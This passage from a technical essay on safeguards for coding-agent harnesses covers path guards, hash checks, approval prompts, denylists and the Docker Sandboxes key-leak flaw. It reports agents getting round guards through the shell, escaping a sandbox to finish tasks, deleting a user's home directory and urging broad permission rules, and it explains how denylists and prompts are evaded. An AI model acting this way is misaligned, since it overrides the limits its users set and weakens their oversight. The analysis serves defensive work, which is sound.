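A path guard with none of these errors still covers only the file tools. Zhong and colleagues attribute 77 of their 290 misuse reports (27%) to a "shell loophole", the largest group among the 147 reports in which a guardrail failed. In these cases, the harness had a rule for its built-in tools, but the agent could read, write or delete the same file with an ordinary shell command. Because the reports are public complaints, the 27% figure does not measure how often this happens in normal use.

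A model may bypass a path guard without meaning to evade it, since trying another way is an ordinary response to an error. Anthropic reports that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, and that Claude models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to finish a task. If so, a rule that covers only one of two routes to a file may become less effective as models improve.

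The guard also applies its rule to a name, and a name doesn't always stay with the same file or folder. If an approved backup script copies a settings file containing a password from Mira's home folder into the workspace, the agent can read the copy because its new path is permitted. The rule can be tied to a folder handle instead, but that isn't right in every case either. Go's `os.Root` follows a folder that someone moves. If Mira renames `shop` to `shop-old` during a session and puts a fresh copy in its place, a guard based on the handle keeps the agent in the old folder, while one based on the name switches it to the new one. The harness should probably stop and ask Mira which folder she wants.

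Hard links are harder to detect than symbolic links. A hard link is a second directory entry for the same file, equal to the first, so there is no target to resolve. Some package managers save disk space by hard-linking library files between projects. If the agent edits one of these files inside the workspace and the harness writes in place, the change also appears in Mira's other projects, even though the path was correct. The operating system counts each file's names, so the harness can refuse to edit a file that has more than one. It can also write the new text to a separate file and give that file the workspace name, which leaves the old content under the other names.

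### Is a workspace check on commands enough?

One response to the shell loophole is to extend the path check to commands. According to *Draw the Line*, Acolyte resolves every argument that looks like a path and blocks the command if one leads outside the workspace. It also starts programs directly with a list of arguments, without a shell to interpret special characters, and removes most environment variables, which often contain passwords and access keys. *Draw the Line* acknowledges that a script can still open a file outside the workspace, but argues that this gap has not caused real problems because models mostly run search, listing and build commands. It attributes the harm to having no boundary at all.

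The reports support the idea that most incidents are ordinary mistakes. Zhong and colleagues found a wrong action by the model in 130 reports and prompt injection in 21, although thefts that the victim never notices are probably underrepresented. A check on commands would also catch some of these mistakes. One agent, asked to find a file in the project, searched the whole home directory. Another tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home directory, because the shell expands `~` to that directory's path. Acolyte starts programs directly rather than through a shell, so `~` would have kept its literal meaning. The 77 shell cases partly support Acolyte's design, since it could stop any command that names the forbidden path.

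However, the evidence doesn't show that such a check prevents most trouble. Zhong and colleagues found that 42% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks among their reports involved harm outside the project, so even a perfect workspace boundary, in the harness or in the kernel, would not have prevented most of them. These figures are evidence against the suggestion in *Draw the Line* that a firm boundary lets people worry less about what happens inside it.

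The check catches a path outside the project only if the path appears in the command. Mira's `python -m pytest` contains no path, and most of the paths that a build uses are in the project's scripts. The claim that scripts cause no real trouble is based on one project's experience, without figures. NVIDIA observes that agents increasingly write and run throwaway scripts. A mistaken path in such a script does the same damage as one on the command line, but the check doesn't detect it.

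Kernel-enforced limits apply to both. NVIDIA considers blocking writes outside the workspace mandatory and wants the operating system to enforce the block. One reason is that some files there, such as a shell's start-up file, run automatically, so a single write to one can lead to code execution. With such limits in place, NVIDIA considers checks on commands redundant but still useful in case someone has misconfigured the sandbox.

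The best argument for the lighter check is practical, because a weaker limit that stays on protects more than a stronger one that the user has turned off. In 41 of Zhong and colleagues' reports, the sandbox didn't suit the work. Some sandboxes blocked tests, builds or access to the graphics processor, and repeated requests to run commands outside the sandbox led users to turn it off.

Better design may reduce this drawback. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux file system that enforces rules on paths no matter which command accesses them. If no rule decides whether to allow an access, YoloFS pauses it and asks the user about that path. They tested it on 112 small tasks with files inside the project, outside it and behind links. Claude Code with YoloFS completed 99% of the tasks with an average of 0.4 interruptions, compared with 98% and 0.9 without it. Each task was a single operation,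 such as copying a file, so the result doesn't show that large builds would run as smoothly.

Mira should therefore use an operating-system sandbox to limit where her commands can write, and keep the path guard for the file tools, which the sandbox may not cover. If no sandbox works on her machine, checking command arguments is much better than her current rules.

### Tests for Mira's harness

The tests should run in a disposable virtual machine with harmless marker files outside the workspace. The tester inspects the markers after each request, because an error message doesn't prove that nothing changed. The last two tests record known limits of the guard.

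| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Start the harness from another folder and read `prices.py` | The harness returns the file in the workspace |
| Read a marker through a path that leaves the workspace with `..` | Denied |
| Read a file in `/home/mira/shop-old` | Denied |
| Read and edit a marker through a symbolic link in the workspace | Both denied, marker unchanged |
| Edit a workspace file through a link that stays inside | Allowed |
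| Create a file in a new subfolder of the workspace | Allowed |
| Create a file under a linked folder that leads outside, then through a link whose outside target is missing | Both denied, nothing new outside |
| Request one existing and one missing file outside the workspace | Identical refusals, so that neither reveals whether the file exists |
| Pause the harness between check and open, and replace the file with a link to a marker | An error or a change to the original file only, marker unchanged |
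| Edit a workspace file that has a hard link outside | Allowed by the path rule alone, denied if the harness also checks the number of names |
| Approve a test run that writes to a marker | The marker changes under Mira's present rules, and the write fails in a sandbox that confines writes to the workspace |

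## Testing hash checks and size caps

A path guard controls which file the agent edits, while Mira's hash check verifies that the file still holds the same bytes as when the agent last read it. An assessor can ignore the possibility of two different files sharing a hash, because nobody has published such a pair for SHA-256. Mistakes are more likely to come from hashing the wrong thing or assuming that a match proves more than it does.

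### What a matching hash leaves open

Hash checks don't detect files that were harmful from the start. If Mira downloads a project that already contains a harmful script, the harness records the script's hash at the first read, and every later check passes. The hash also covers only a file's content, so making the file executable or changing its owner doesn't change the hash.

The hash can also match if someone changed the file and then restored it between the two readings. Suppose Mira changes the tax rate in `prices.py` from 0.20 to 0.25 for a minute, then changes it back. If the agent's tests ran during that minute, their results are based on the 0.25 rate, but the hash still matches.

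Sometimes the hash differs even though nothing important has changed. Git, a version control system, can convert line endings when it writes files to disk, so the same text may have different bytes on two computers. This affects Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents inside virtual machines and lets developers sign packaged agent configurations. According to Docker's release notes, the signing command's recovery instructions now preserve the original bytes even if a project is set to convert line endings.

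Four tests cover the hash check in Mira's harness:

- Read a file, change one character in an editor, and request an edit elsewhere in the file. The harness should deny it.
- Read a file, then request an edit to a file of the same name in another folder. The harness should deny it, because the agent hasn't read that file.
- Let the harness return only the first part of a long file, then request an edit further down. The harness should require another read, because a hash of the whole file doesn't show that the model received the whole file.
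- Pause the harness between the hash check and the write, and save the file from an editor. The saved text should survive.

A harness fails the last test if it only checks the hash and then writes the file. Locking the file helps little on Linux, where ordinary locks restrict only the programs that also use them. A better method is to write the new version to a temporary file and swap the two files in one step, which Linux supports. The harness then hashes the version it swapped out. If that hash doesn't match the recorded one, the harness swaps the files back and denies the edit.

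### Two correct edits that charge tax twice

Even a perfect check of one file can miss a change in another. Suppose the shop's `catalog.py` lists product prices and its `checkout.py` adds up an order. The prices exclude tax and the checkout doesn't add it, so customers pay too little. Mira asks the agent to find out why, then starts looking into it herself.

| Time | Agent | Mira |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Reads both files and finds no tax in either | Reads both files and finds no tax in either |
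| 10:02 | Works out a correction to `checkout.py` | Raises every price in `catalog.py` by 20 percent |
| 10:03 | Edits `checkout.py` so that it adds 20 percent | |

Before the last step, the harness checks the hash of `checkout.py`. The file hasn't changed, so the hash matches and the edit goes through. Either the change to the listed price or the edit to the checkout would have fixed the shop on its own, but together they add the 20% tax twice. A product that costs 100 euros before tax is now listed at 120, and the customer pays 144.

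Database engineers call this write skew. Two transactions read the same data and then write to different parts of it, and together they break a condition that each would have preserved alone. In their strictest setting, databases prevent this by allowing only results that could have come from running the transactions one at a time in some order. If Mira had finished first, the agent would have found tax in the catalogue and left the checkout unchanged.

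The harness can apply the same idea by storing the hash of every file the agent has read and checking them all before each edit. This would cause many needless refusals. If the agent has read 40 files and each has an independent 1% chance of changing before the edit, the chance that at least one has changed is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. Most of those changes will have nothing to do with the edit. Having the model list the files each edit depends on would reduce the refusals, but the check would then rely on the model's judgement.

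Giving the agent its own copy of the project doesn't solve the problem either. When Mira merges the two versions, Git reports no conflict because the changes are in different files. A test that checks the total of a sample order would catch the error if she runs it on the merged version, but it could pass on each copy separately.

### How often agents rely on stale information

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied this problem across tool calls. An agent reads something in one call and acts on it in a later one, and the information may have changed in between. Their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, is named after this time-of-check to time-of-use gap. It builds on AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated banking, travel, office and Slack messaging tools. They removed AgentDojo's prompt injection tasks and those with fewer than two tool calls, which left 66 of the 97. They then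 labelled a task by hand as vulnerable if a later call depended on something read earlier staying the same, and it could have changed in between. By this definition, 56 of the 66 were vulnerable.

The label marks an opportunity for an error, so the 85% doesn't mean agents went wrong in 85% of tasks. The pattern is common because almost any useful job involves looking something up and then acting on it.

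Lilienthal and Hong tried three defences with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The first rewrote the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. It reduced vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. They attribute the small effect to the tasks being so explicit that the agent had little choice of tools.

The second was a monitor meant to stop the agent before it completed a risky check and use, and to alert the user. GPT-4o reviewed all ordered pairs of tools in advance and labelled those it judged could be risky in this way. The monitor detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences among the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% among the agent's own. The labels were based only on tool descriptions, but whether a pair is risky depends on the task.

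The third defence combined two tools into one, so the harness carried out both steps without returning to the model. In the Slack environment, this cut the average time between the steps by 96%, from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. If outside changes arrive at random moments, about 96% fewer should fall between the steps, but the defence does less to stop an attacker who can choose the moment.

With all three defences in place, the share of executed runs containing such a flaw fell from 12% to 8%. On 66 tasks, that is a drop from roughly eight runs to five, which could be chance. The paper doesn't explain why 55 of 66 plans counted as vulnerable but only 12% of executed runs did. So neither 12% nor 8% is a good estimate of how often a coding agent acts on stale information.

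The result for fused tools is more useful because the mechanism is clear. Fusing saves the time the model would spend interpreting the first result, so it works only if the second step doesn't need that interpretation. A hash check and a write can be a single operation, but the model has to interpret `catalog.py` before it can decide what to do about `checkout.py`, so those steps can't be fused.

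*Atomicity for Agents* (2026) finds the same gap inside a single step of a browser agent. The page can change after the agent chooses where to click, so that the same click does something different. A harness for browser agents therefore has to check the target again at the moment of the click, even if the agent has just looked at the page.

### Approvals that survive a change

Stale approvals are a closely related problem. Rashidi observes that researchers study timing races and threats from MCP tools separately, although in both cases a program validates one state and acts on another. Months can pass between an approval and an action that relies on it.

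Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had a flaw of this kind in 2025, listed as CVE-2025-54136. A project can include a configuration file that names MCP servers and the commands that start them. Cursor asked the user to approve a server once, and in version 1.2.4 and earlier, the approval remained valid even if someone later changed the command. Anyone able to write to a shared project could therefore replace a harmless, approved command with one that ran their own code on a colleague's machine. Version 1.3 asks for approval again after a change.

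This repair is easy to implement with a hash check. The harness hashes the whole entry when the user approves it, hashes it again at each start, and asks for approval again if the hash has changed. But if the entry starts a script in the project, the script can change without changing the entry's hash, so the harness also has to hash the script or run it from a place that neither the agent nor the project can write to.

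### The Docker Sandboxes flaw

A sandbox that records what the user approved also needs to compare that record with what happens later. Docker Sandboxes is meant to keep a developer's access keys away from the agent, an approach that NVIDIA recommends for agents in general. The agent sends its requests with a placeholder, and a proxy outside the virtual machine replaces it with the real key. A packaged agent configuration, called a kit, determines which destinations receive the key. Since version 0.43.0, released on 15 September 2026, Docker has recorded the domains that the developer approves for each kit.

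The proxy never read that record, according to The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API Keys* (2026). It checked only that an approval existed for the service, such as Anthropic or GitHub, and then sent the key to whatever domains the current version of the kit listed. Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs demonstrated this with a dummy key. He approved a kit whose only destination was Anthropic's own address, then replaced it with a version that named his test server. The next sandbox started without an approval prompt, and the key arrived at his server. Deleting the original sandbox didn't cancel the approval.

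Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026. The flaw's official description, which Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026) reproduces, confirms that earlier versions "recorded approved credential destinations but did not enforce them". It adds that an attack works only if the developer has already approved the service and then launches the modified kit. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* notes that one earlier approval was enough to expose a real key.

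Kennedy, who found the flaw, rated its severity 8.2 out of 10 on version 3.1 of CVSS, the usual severity scale, after correcting an initial 9.3. On version 4.0, he rated it 6.9 and Docker, the vendor, rated it 5.6. The version 4.0 scores differ over whether to count harm to the account behind a stolen key. That harm clearly counts for a developer, because all sandboxes on the machine share the keys by default and a GitHub key often permits changes to source code. No attacks using the flaw had been reported when it became public.

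Stronger digests alone didn't fix the flaw, because the proxy made its decision without looking at the approved destinations. According to Docker's release notes, version 0.54.0, released two weeks before the fix, introduced stronger digests for checking kit permissions, and users might have to confirm existing permissions again.

The fix enforces the approved destinations for keys and for OAuth, a standard that grants access through a login. According to *请升级* ("Please upgrade") on the Chinese news site IT之家, Docker now also treats an approval that lists no destinations as missing. This is the safer default because older or damaged records then lead to a prompt instead of a leak. PCQuest advises developers to upgrade and to review the permissions of the third-party kits they already use.

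A test for this class of flaw needs two versions of a harmless kit and a dummy key. The tester approves the first version, changes only the destination, and starts the second. The tester then checks whether the key arrives anywhere, because the log may not show that it was sent. Docker's log recorded the connection as allowed but omitted the proxy's insertion of a key. Chinaei protects the audit log with a chain of hashes, so that altering any entry invalidates the chain. Such a chain would have proved that Docker's log was intact, but the log would still have omitted the key's insertion.

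### When to ask again

Docker's repair locks what the approval permits and lets the rest of the kit change. Hashing the entire kit would be stricter, but every correction to a help text would then trigger a new prompt, and users who see many prompts tend to approve them without reading them. Checking only the destinations avoids this, but it doesn't protect against a new version that harms the project in some other way.

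Developers can also pin the version of a kit they use. Docker's documentation says that a kit from a Git repository follows the default branch unless the user names a branch, tag or commit. A branch changes as commits are added, and the repository's owner can move a tag to a different commit. A commit identifier is a hash of the content and its history, so naming a commit fixes what the developer gets. However, developers who do this no longer get security fixes automatically. By contrast, the names of Docker's built-in agents have, since version 0.51.0, resolved to published kits with the tag `latest`, whose content changes over time.

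NVIDIA wants a fresh approval for each action that breaks the isolation rules, such as a connection to a destination the sandbox would otherwise block. "Allow-once / run-many is not an adequate control", it writes in its guidance. It also warns there that repeated prompts lead users to approve without reading. Both points are right, so it is probably best to keep such actions rare and to ask about changes in the fields that matter. Mira should see a prompt with the old and new values side by side if the command or destination of an approved tool changes, but a new icon doesn't need an immediate prompt.

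Approvals can also be temporary. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a research system that issues permissions for one subtask and withdraws them when the subtask ends. This limits the harm from a later change, even if nobody detects it. It only works if the harness can detect when a subtask ends, and nothing marks that point in Mira's harness.

The item a user approved can also change within seconds. Docker fixed this problem in its command for removing sandboxes, which now avoids deleting a different sandbox that took the same name after the user confirmed the removal. Mira's harness should handle any confirmed deletion the same way, by recording the file's identity as well as its name.

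### Services that change behind a fixed description

Hash checks protect against much less when a tool's code runs on somebody else's computer. Suppose Mira connects the agent to a remote exchange-rate service. The harness receives a description of the tool and a schema of its arguments, hashes both, and checks the hashes before each call. If the operator later changes the rate calculation or starts storing every query, both hashes will still match, because the harness never receives the code and can't hash it.

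For the same reason, a tool description pinned at first use may have been misleading from the start. Chinaei ranks tool descriptions below every other source of information, including untrusted tool results, because a compromised server can alter them to steer the agent. A hash that covers only the argument schema, as in Chinaei's fifth hard boundary, doesn't detect changes to the text the model uses to decide when to call the tool, so the hash should cover everything the model receives about the tool.

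Running a fixed version of the tool locally makes the hash a check on its behaviour again, as long as the program doesn't fetch more code. If the service has to be remote, the harness can check its answers. A rule that rejects any exchange rate more than 10 percent away from yesterday's would catch a large error, but not an error of 2 percent on every order. It would also stop work on the rare day when a currency really moves that far.

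### What the published size limits admit

Size caps don't depend on earlier state, so they're easier to test, but the total text they allow is easy to underestimate. Chinaei's hard boundaries allow 10,000 characters per text argument and 100 calls per tool in a session. One tool with one text argument can therefore pass 100 × 10,000 = 1,000,000 characters, about the length of two novels. A second text argument doubles that, and each additional tool has its own 100 calls. Mira's harness has the same cap per argument but no limit on calls, so it doesn't limit the total.

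These limits do hinder the theft of large datasets. Copying a customer database of 50 million characters would take 5,000 calls at the maximum length, and the 100-call limit would stop it after 2% of the data.

No usable length limit could stop small secrets from leaking. An access key for Amazon's cloud, AWS, consists of a 20-character identifier and a 40-character secret. A million characters have room for more than 16,000 such pairs, and the secret alone fits within Chinaei's tightest cap, which is 50 characters for optional fields. Chinaei therefore uses a separate rule that recognises the formats of known credentials.

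An exposed key can also be in use before anyone notices. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) reports an experiment in which Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University published 300 software images containing decoy keys. In the first round of 100 images, the median time until somebody tried the AWS key was 51 seconds, and 93% of the keys were in use within five minutes. Bots constantly search the public places where the images were published, so a key that leaks to an obscure server may last longer. The experiment also suggests that restricting a key's permissions protects better than a size cap. Some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys in the second round had restricted permissions, and nobody used any of those to run a model.

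A tester should try arguments of exactly 10,000 and 10,001 characters, then repeat the test with accented letters and emoji. A character in UTF-8 can take up to four bytes, so a 10,000-character cap can admit 40,000 bytes. The harness must also check all of what it executes. If it shortens a long argument for the check but then passes on the full version, part of the request goes unchecked. The Hacker News (2026) reported a Docker Engine flaw in which a crafted request could reach the authorisation check without its body, so the check could allow a request it would otherwise have denied.

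The sandbox should also report when it refuses an input. Docker Sandboxes, for example, ignores pasted images above 64 MiB and gives the agent an empty clipboard. Without an error message, the agent may carry on as if there had been no image.

### Deletions and very small edits

A size cap limits how much the agent can write in one call, but deleting text requires writing very little. Mira's edit tool does limit deletion by accident, because the model has to quote the text it replaces. One call can therefore remove at most 10,000 characters, so emptying a 50,000-character file takes five calls. Some harnesses also have a tool that replaces a whole file. One call to that tool with empty text erases a file of any length without exceeding the size cap.

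An agent can delete the end of a file by accident. If the harness truncates a long file before giving it to the model, the model may mistake the first part for the whole file and write only that part back. The path is correct, the hash matches because the harness computed it from the complete file, and the new text passes the size cap because it is shorter than the old text. The harness can prevent this by refusing to overwrite a whole file when the model has seen only part of it.

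At the other extreme, changing one character can reverse a rule. The shop waives the shipping charge with the line `if total > 50:`. If the agent replaces `>` with `<`, small orders ship free and large ones pay. A maximum length short enough to block this edit would block every other edit too. A test with one small and one large order would catch the error immediately.

### Budgets, alarms and their cost in blocked work

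A cumulative budget limits the total number of characters sent in a session, not just the number in each call. If Mira allowed 20,000 characters per session through a tool that sends data elsewhere, that would be 2% of the million characters that Chinaei's two limits allow. This is still enough for 333 AWS key pairs, so the budget only protects against bulk theft. The counter should cover all such tools together and continue across sessions, or the agent gets a new allowance with every restart.

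The same budget would work poorly for edits. A job of 30 edits with 1,000 characters each would stop after 20 and leave the shop partly changed. Mira can set a large budget for edits inside the workspace, because she can undo them, and a small one for outgoing data, because she can't get it back. When the edit budget runs out, the harness should ask her whether to continue.

A minimum-size alarm addresses the opposite problem. It might refer an edit to Mira whenever a file would shrink by more than half. This catches the accidental truncation described above, along with empty files, but not edits that replace good text with useless text of the same length. If truncation is rare, most alarms will also be false. Suppose 1 edit in 500 truncates a file, and the alarm catches 90% of these but also fires on 2% of normal edits. In 10,000 edits, there would be 18 true alarms and about 200 false ones,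 so Mira would have to check about 12 alarms carefully to find one real loss. The alarm would also fire every time an edit moved most of a long file's content to a new file.

Deletion limits cap how much the agent can remove in one call and over the session. They should count removed lines rather than the change in file size, which doesn't reveal a deletion if the agent adds as much as it removes. The session limit catches an agent that gradually empties a file through edits too small to trigger a single-edit alarm. Deletion limits can also block the cleanup of old code, and they count moving a 300-line function to another file as a 300-line deletion unless the harness detects the same text at its destination.

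Some of these refusals are unnecessary if deletions can be undone. Rashidi cites DeltaBox, which saves and restores an agent's working state in a few milliseconds by storing only what has changed, and another system that was reported to roll back successfully in every case of its own evaluation. With saved versions, Mira could allow most deletions and set the limit high. Saved versions don't help once something outside the workspace has acted on the changed file, as the nightly job would after the edit to `settings.ini`.

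The right thresholds depend on the work, and Mira can find them by testing a proposed rule on logs of past sessions before she turns it on. A rule that wrongly stops 1% of edits interrupts a session of 200 edits twice on average, and a developer interrupted this often every day may well switch the rule off.

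## Commands that were approved and still do harm

Mira's approval rule covers only the start of a command, so the harness can follow it throughout a session and still let a command delete a database or leak a password. Her other rules help little, because the path guard and the hash check don't apply to commands and almost any harmful command fits within the size cap.

### The gate of three lists

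*One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes the gate that agents with a shell tool commonly use. The harness first checks each command against a denylist and rejects any match. It then checks the rest against an allowlist and runs any match without asking. All other commands form the "ask" list, which the harness refers to the user or, in some products, to a second model. Users can usually edit the deny and allow rules, and some harnesses let them add a rule while answering a prompt.

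A harmful command can get through this gate in four ways:

- No deny rule matches it. This is the only test left if the user has switched prompts off.
- An allow rule matches it, so a decision from an earlier day covers it.
- A person sees the prompt and agrees.
- An automated reviewer agrees.

Mira's harness has no lists yet and refers every command to her. If she adds lists, she needs to know how far she can rely on each one.

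### What 1,709 denylists leave out

A deny rule matches the text of a command, but whoever writes it wants to prevent an effect that many different commands can have. Zhong and colleagues found that a command filter failed in 52 of their 290 misuse reports because it didn't take effects into account. Chen and Lin measured how often real denylists have this weakness. They collected 1,709 lists, containing 13,332 rules, from projects on GitHub. Of these lists, 1,000 were for Claude Code, 573 for OpenCode and 136 for Codex.

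The study defines an operation by the change it leaves behind, such as "this file's contents appear in the output" or "this file no longer exists". It covers seven kinds: reading, writing, creating, deleting and copying a file, and changing its permissions or owner. A denylist blocks an operation if it matches at least one command that performs the operation. The block is complete if the list matches every such command on the machine, and incomplete otherwise. The study doesn't count operations that no rule blocks, because whoever wrote the denylist may have had no reason to forbid them.

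One of the lists blocks six common ways of displaying files with `.env` in their names. These files often hold passwords, and other standard commands can still display them.

To find the missing commands, Chen and Lin had a language model read each command's documentation and propose ways the command might perform an operation. They ran every proposal in a sandbox on a file containing a random marker and checked the effect, for example whether the marker appeared in the output, so the model's mistakes couldn't produce false findings. The evaluation took three hours and cost $25 in model fees.

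Of the lists that blocked a given operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% blocked it incompletely, depending on the operation. Lists from popular projects sometimes did better, but the rate of incomplete blocking stayed above 44% in every popularity group and for all three agents. Only 11 lists came from projects with at least 1,000 stars, so the study provides little evidence about the most carefully maintained lists.

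Chen and Lin name two root causes. One is ignorance, meaning that list writers don't know about a command. For most operations, the less widely installed a command is, the more likely it is to get past a list. The other is versatility, meaning that list writers leave a command off because it has many harmless uses. Commands that can perform several of the seven operations get past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that can perform only one. This comparison doesn't show that anyone left a command off on purpose, because a command that can perform more operations has more chances to be counted, even if no list writer ever considered it.

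A third possible explanation is that people who write the lists overlook commands whose abilities are hidden. The rates count against this, since 40.1% of commands whose short help page mentions the operation got past a list, compared with 5.7% of the others. But they don't settle it, because the second group may be much larger and could still account for more of the commands that got past. For example, 5.7% of 1,000 commands is 57, while 40.1% of 100 is about 40.

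Completing a denylist is laborious. An author who wants to block file reading completely has to add an average of 217 commands, compared with 54 for deletion and 3 for permission changes. Fully blocking every operation that a list already partly blocks takes 180 additions on average and up to 603. These numbers are for one standard Debian Linux installation, and any new package may add more commands. Many of the missing commands are everyday tools, so blocking them would interrupt ordinary work.

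### How much the denylist study proves

The study covers only file operations, so it doesn't measure how well denylists stop data from leaving over the network. It also infers what developers intended from the rules they wrote. If a developer denies one deletion command because she once mistyped it, the study assumes she wants to prevent all deletion and counts her list as fragile, even though the list prevents the accident she had in mind.

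Chen and Lin assume an adversary who knows the list and dictates the agent's commands. An agent that makes an honest mistake is more likely to use a common command, which the list probably contains. After a refusal, though, it may try another route, as in the shell loophole. In other respects the figures are too low, because the model that generated the commands can't have generated every possible one.

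The gate sends unlisted commands to the ask list instead of running them automatically. Chen and Lin consider this a weak safeguard because users approve 93% of requests. If users review requests well, an incomplete denylist does much less damage than the study implies.

Even lists written by an agent's developer can miss dangerous commands. Claude Code's auto mode has a built-in list of commands that can run arbitrary code, such as script interpreters. The harness sends these to the automated reviewer even if a user's allow rule covers them. Anthropic acknowledges in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that any such list "will inevitably be incomplete". Chen and Lin found that the list omits a standard Unix utility that can also run arbitrary code, and they reported it to Anthropic. If a user has allowed that utility, commands may run through it without review.

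Better text matching helps with disguised commands. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a filter that rewrites each command into a plain form before checking it, so that different spellings of the same command match the same rule. The filter gave the expected verdict in 95.0% of 300 test cases that Yang wrote, and in 96.7% of 630 others after Yang had patched the rules. Both figures include harmless commands, so they don't show what share of dangerous commands got through. The rewriting also doesn't help if the agent uses a different program to get the forbidden effect.

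Some security rules can't be written as command patterns. "Never commit secrets", for example, concerns the content of a file, which permission patterns don't inspect. *CLAUDE.md* files hold written instructions for Claude Code. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines how many of the security rules in these files Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce. A classifier put the share at 16.6%, but a comparison with human labels showed this was too high.

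### Allow rules that cover too much

Suppose Mira gets tired of approving test runs and sets the harness to allow all commands that begin with `python`. Her rule also covers every Python script the agent writes later, whatever the script does. A rule for the exact command `python -m pytest` is narrower, but it still covers test files the agent has just edited.

Broad allow rules are common. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. It adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter, which is nearly as broad. Together, these groups make up almost half of active users if the percentages are of all active users, or about a quarter if they are only of those who wrote a rule. 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

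OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizable minority let every command beginning with `python` run outside the sandbox. One settings file permanently allowed the agent to start a second agent with its checks switched off.

The design of approval prompts encourages users to approve broad rules. Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace one word in a file outside the project. Codex wrapped the edit in a longer script with error handling, then offered to stop asking about in-place edits of any kind. A rule for that exact script would probably never match another command, so only the broad rule would reduce future prompts. Claude Code ignores the broadest allow rules while auto mode is on, but they apply again when the user switches modes.

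Deciding in advance might still protect people better than answering prompts one by one. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user requested. One group approved each action, another had an automated reviewer, and the third chose a standing rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four consequences, such as spending money or deleting something.

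The group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than the group with individual approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points less than the group with the automated reviewer. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions at a prompt. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, a person had approved 133, and the other 15 ran under an allow rule. The tasks were everyday ones such as email and purchases, and developers may behave differently. Still, the result is a reason to measure how people answer prompts before counting an "ask" rule as protection.

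### What a permission prompt leaves out

An approval prompt shows the text of a command, but not the other code that the command may run. If the command deletes one named file, the user can tell nearly everything it will do from the text. But a build command reads the project's build file, which may call scripts that call other scripts, and some packages run their own code when an install command installs them.

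Zhong and colleagues give the example of a project that depends on a malicious package. During the build, the package's script reads the user's SSH key and changes the shell's settings. The approval prompt shows the same command it would show for a harmless build, so reading it more carefully wouldn't help. The user would have to inspect the files the command uses, which isn't practical for a large project with many packages.

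Agents often miss such effects too. Zhong and colleagues built 11 small tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. The code that did the damage was in a short, readable script in some tasks and hidden in a compiled program in others. Claude Code and Copilot each avoided the harm in only one task. Claude Code did so by analysing the program and asking the user before going on. Codex asked each time to run the command outside its sandbox, but its prompt didn't describe the harmful effects, so the user would have had to decide without knowing about them.

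The results improved when the agent received a list of changed files after each command. With YoloFS, which provides such a list and can restore an earlier state, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of the 11 tasks. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, for instance by mistaking overwritten settings for part of an installation. YoloFS still held those changes back for the user to reject. Such a list gives a person specific changes to judge, but it can't protect a secret that a command has already read and sent away.

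Problems with user review played a part in 105 of the 290 misuse reports. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt didn't contain enough information for a sound decision, with a few reports involving both. The two problems are connected, since users who get hundreds of prompts they can't evaluate have a good reason to turn prompts off.

### Does a 93% approval rate mean that nobody reads the prompts?

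The 93% approval rate for Claude Code comes from Anthropic, whose figure from August 2026 is 97%. Most prompts are harmless, and a careful user should approve those. Chen and Lin take the 93% as a sign that users approve almost anything without thinking, which may well be true but doesn't follow from the figure.

Suppose Mira's harness shows 1,000 prompts, 2 of them harmful. A careful reviewer refuses both, along with 68 harmless ones for ordinary reasons, such as not wanting to run a slow test right then. Another reviewer refuses 7% of prompts at random.

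| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts refused | 68 | 69.86 |
| Harmful prompts refused | 2 | 0.14 |
| Approval rate | 93% | 93% |
| Harmful commands that run | 0 | 1.86 |

Suppose two reviewers each approve 93% of 1,000 commands, two of which are harmful. One reviewer rejects both harmful commands, while the other approves commands at random and has an 86% chance (0.93²) of letting both through. A careful reviewer who rejected only the harmful commands would approve 99.8%, so a very high approval rate is compatible with perfect protection.

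Let *h* be the share of prompts that are harmful, *f* the share of harmless prompts that the reviewer refuses, and *m* the share of harmful prompts that the reviewer approves. The approval rate is then (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*) + *hm*. With *h* = 0.002, raising *m* from 0 to 1, so that the reviewer misses every harmful prompt instead of none, raises the approval rate by only 0.2 percentage points. The approval rate is therefore almost useless as a measure of *m*. For the same reason, the higher figure from August doesn't show that users have become less careful. The agents may have requested fewer objectionable commands.

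Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its permission requests. They may read plans more closely, but they may also have more reasons to reject a plan, since there are usually several sensible ways to do a job.

Users can also supervise an agent by interrupting it while it works. According to Anthropic, experienced users auto-approve about twice as often as new ones, but they also interrupt more often. Interrupting can stop a long job that is going wrong, but it doesn't help with a command that finishes in a second.

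### Planting dangerous commands among the prompts

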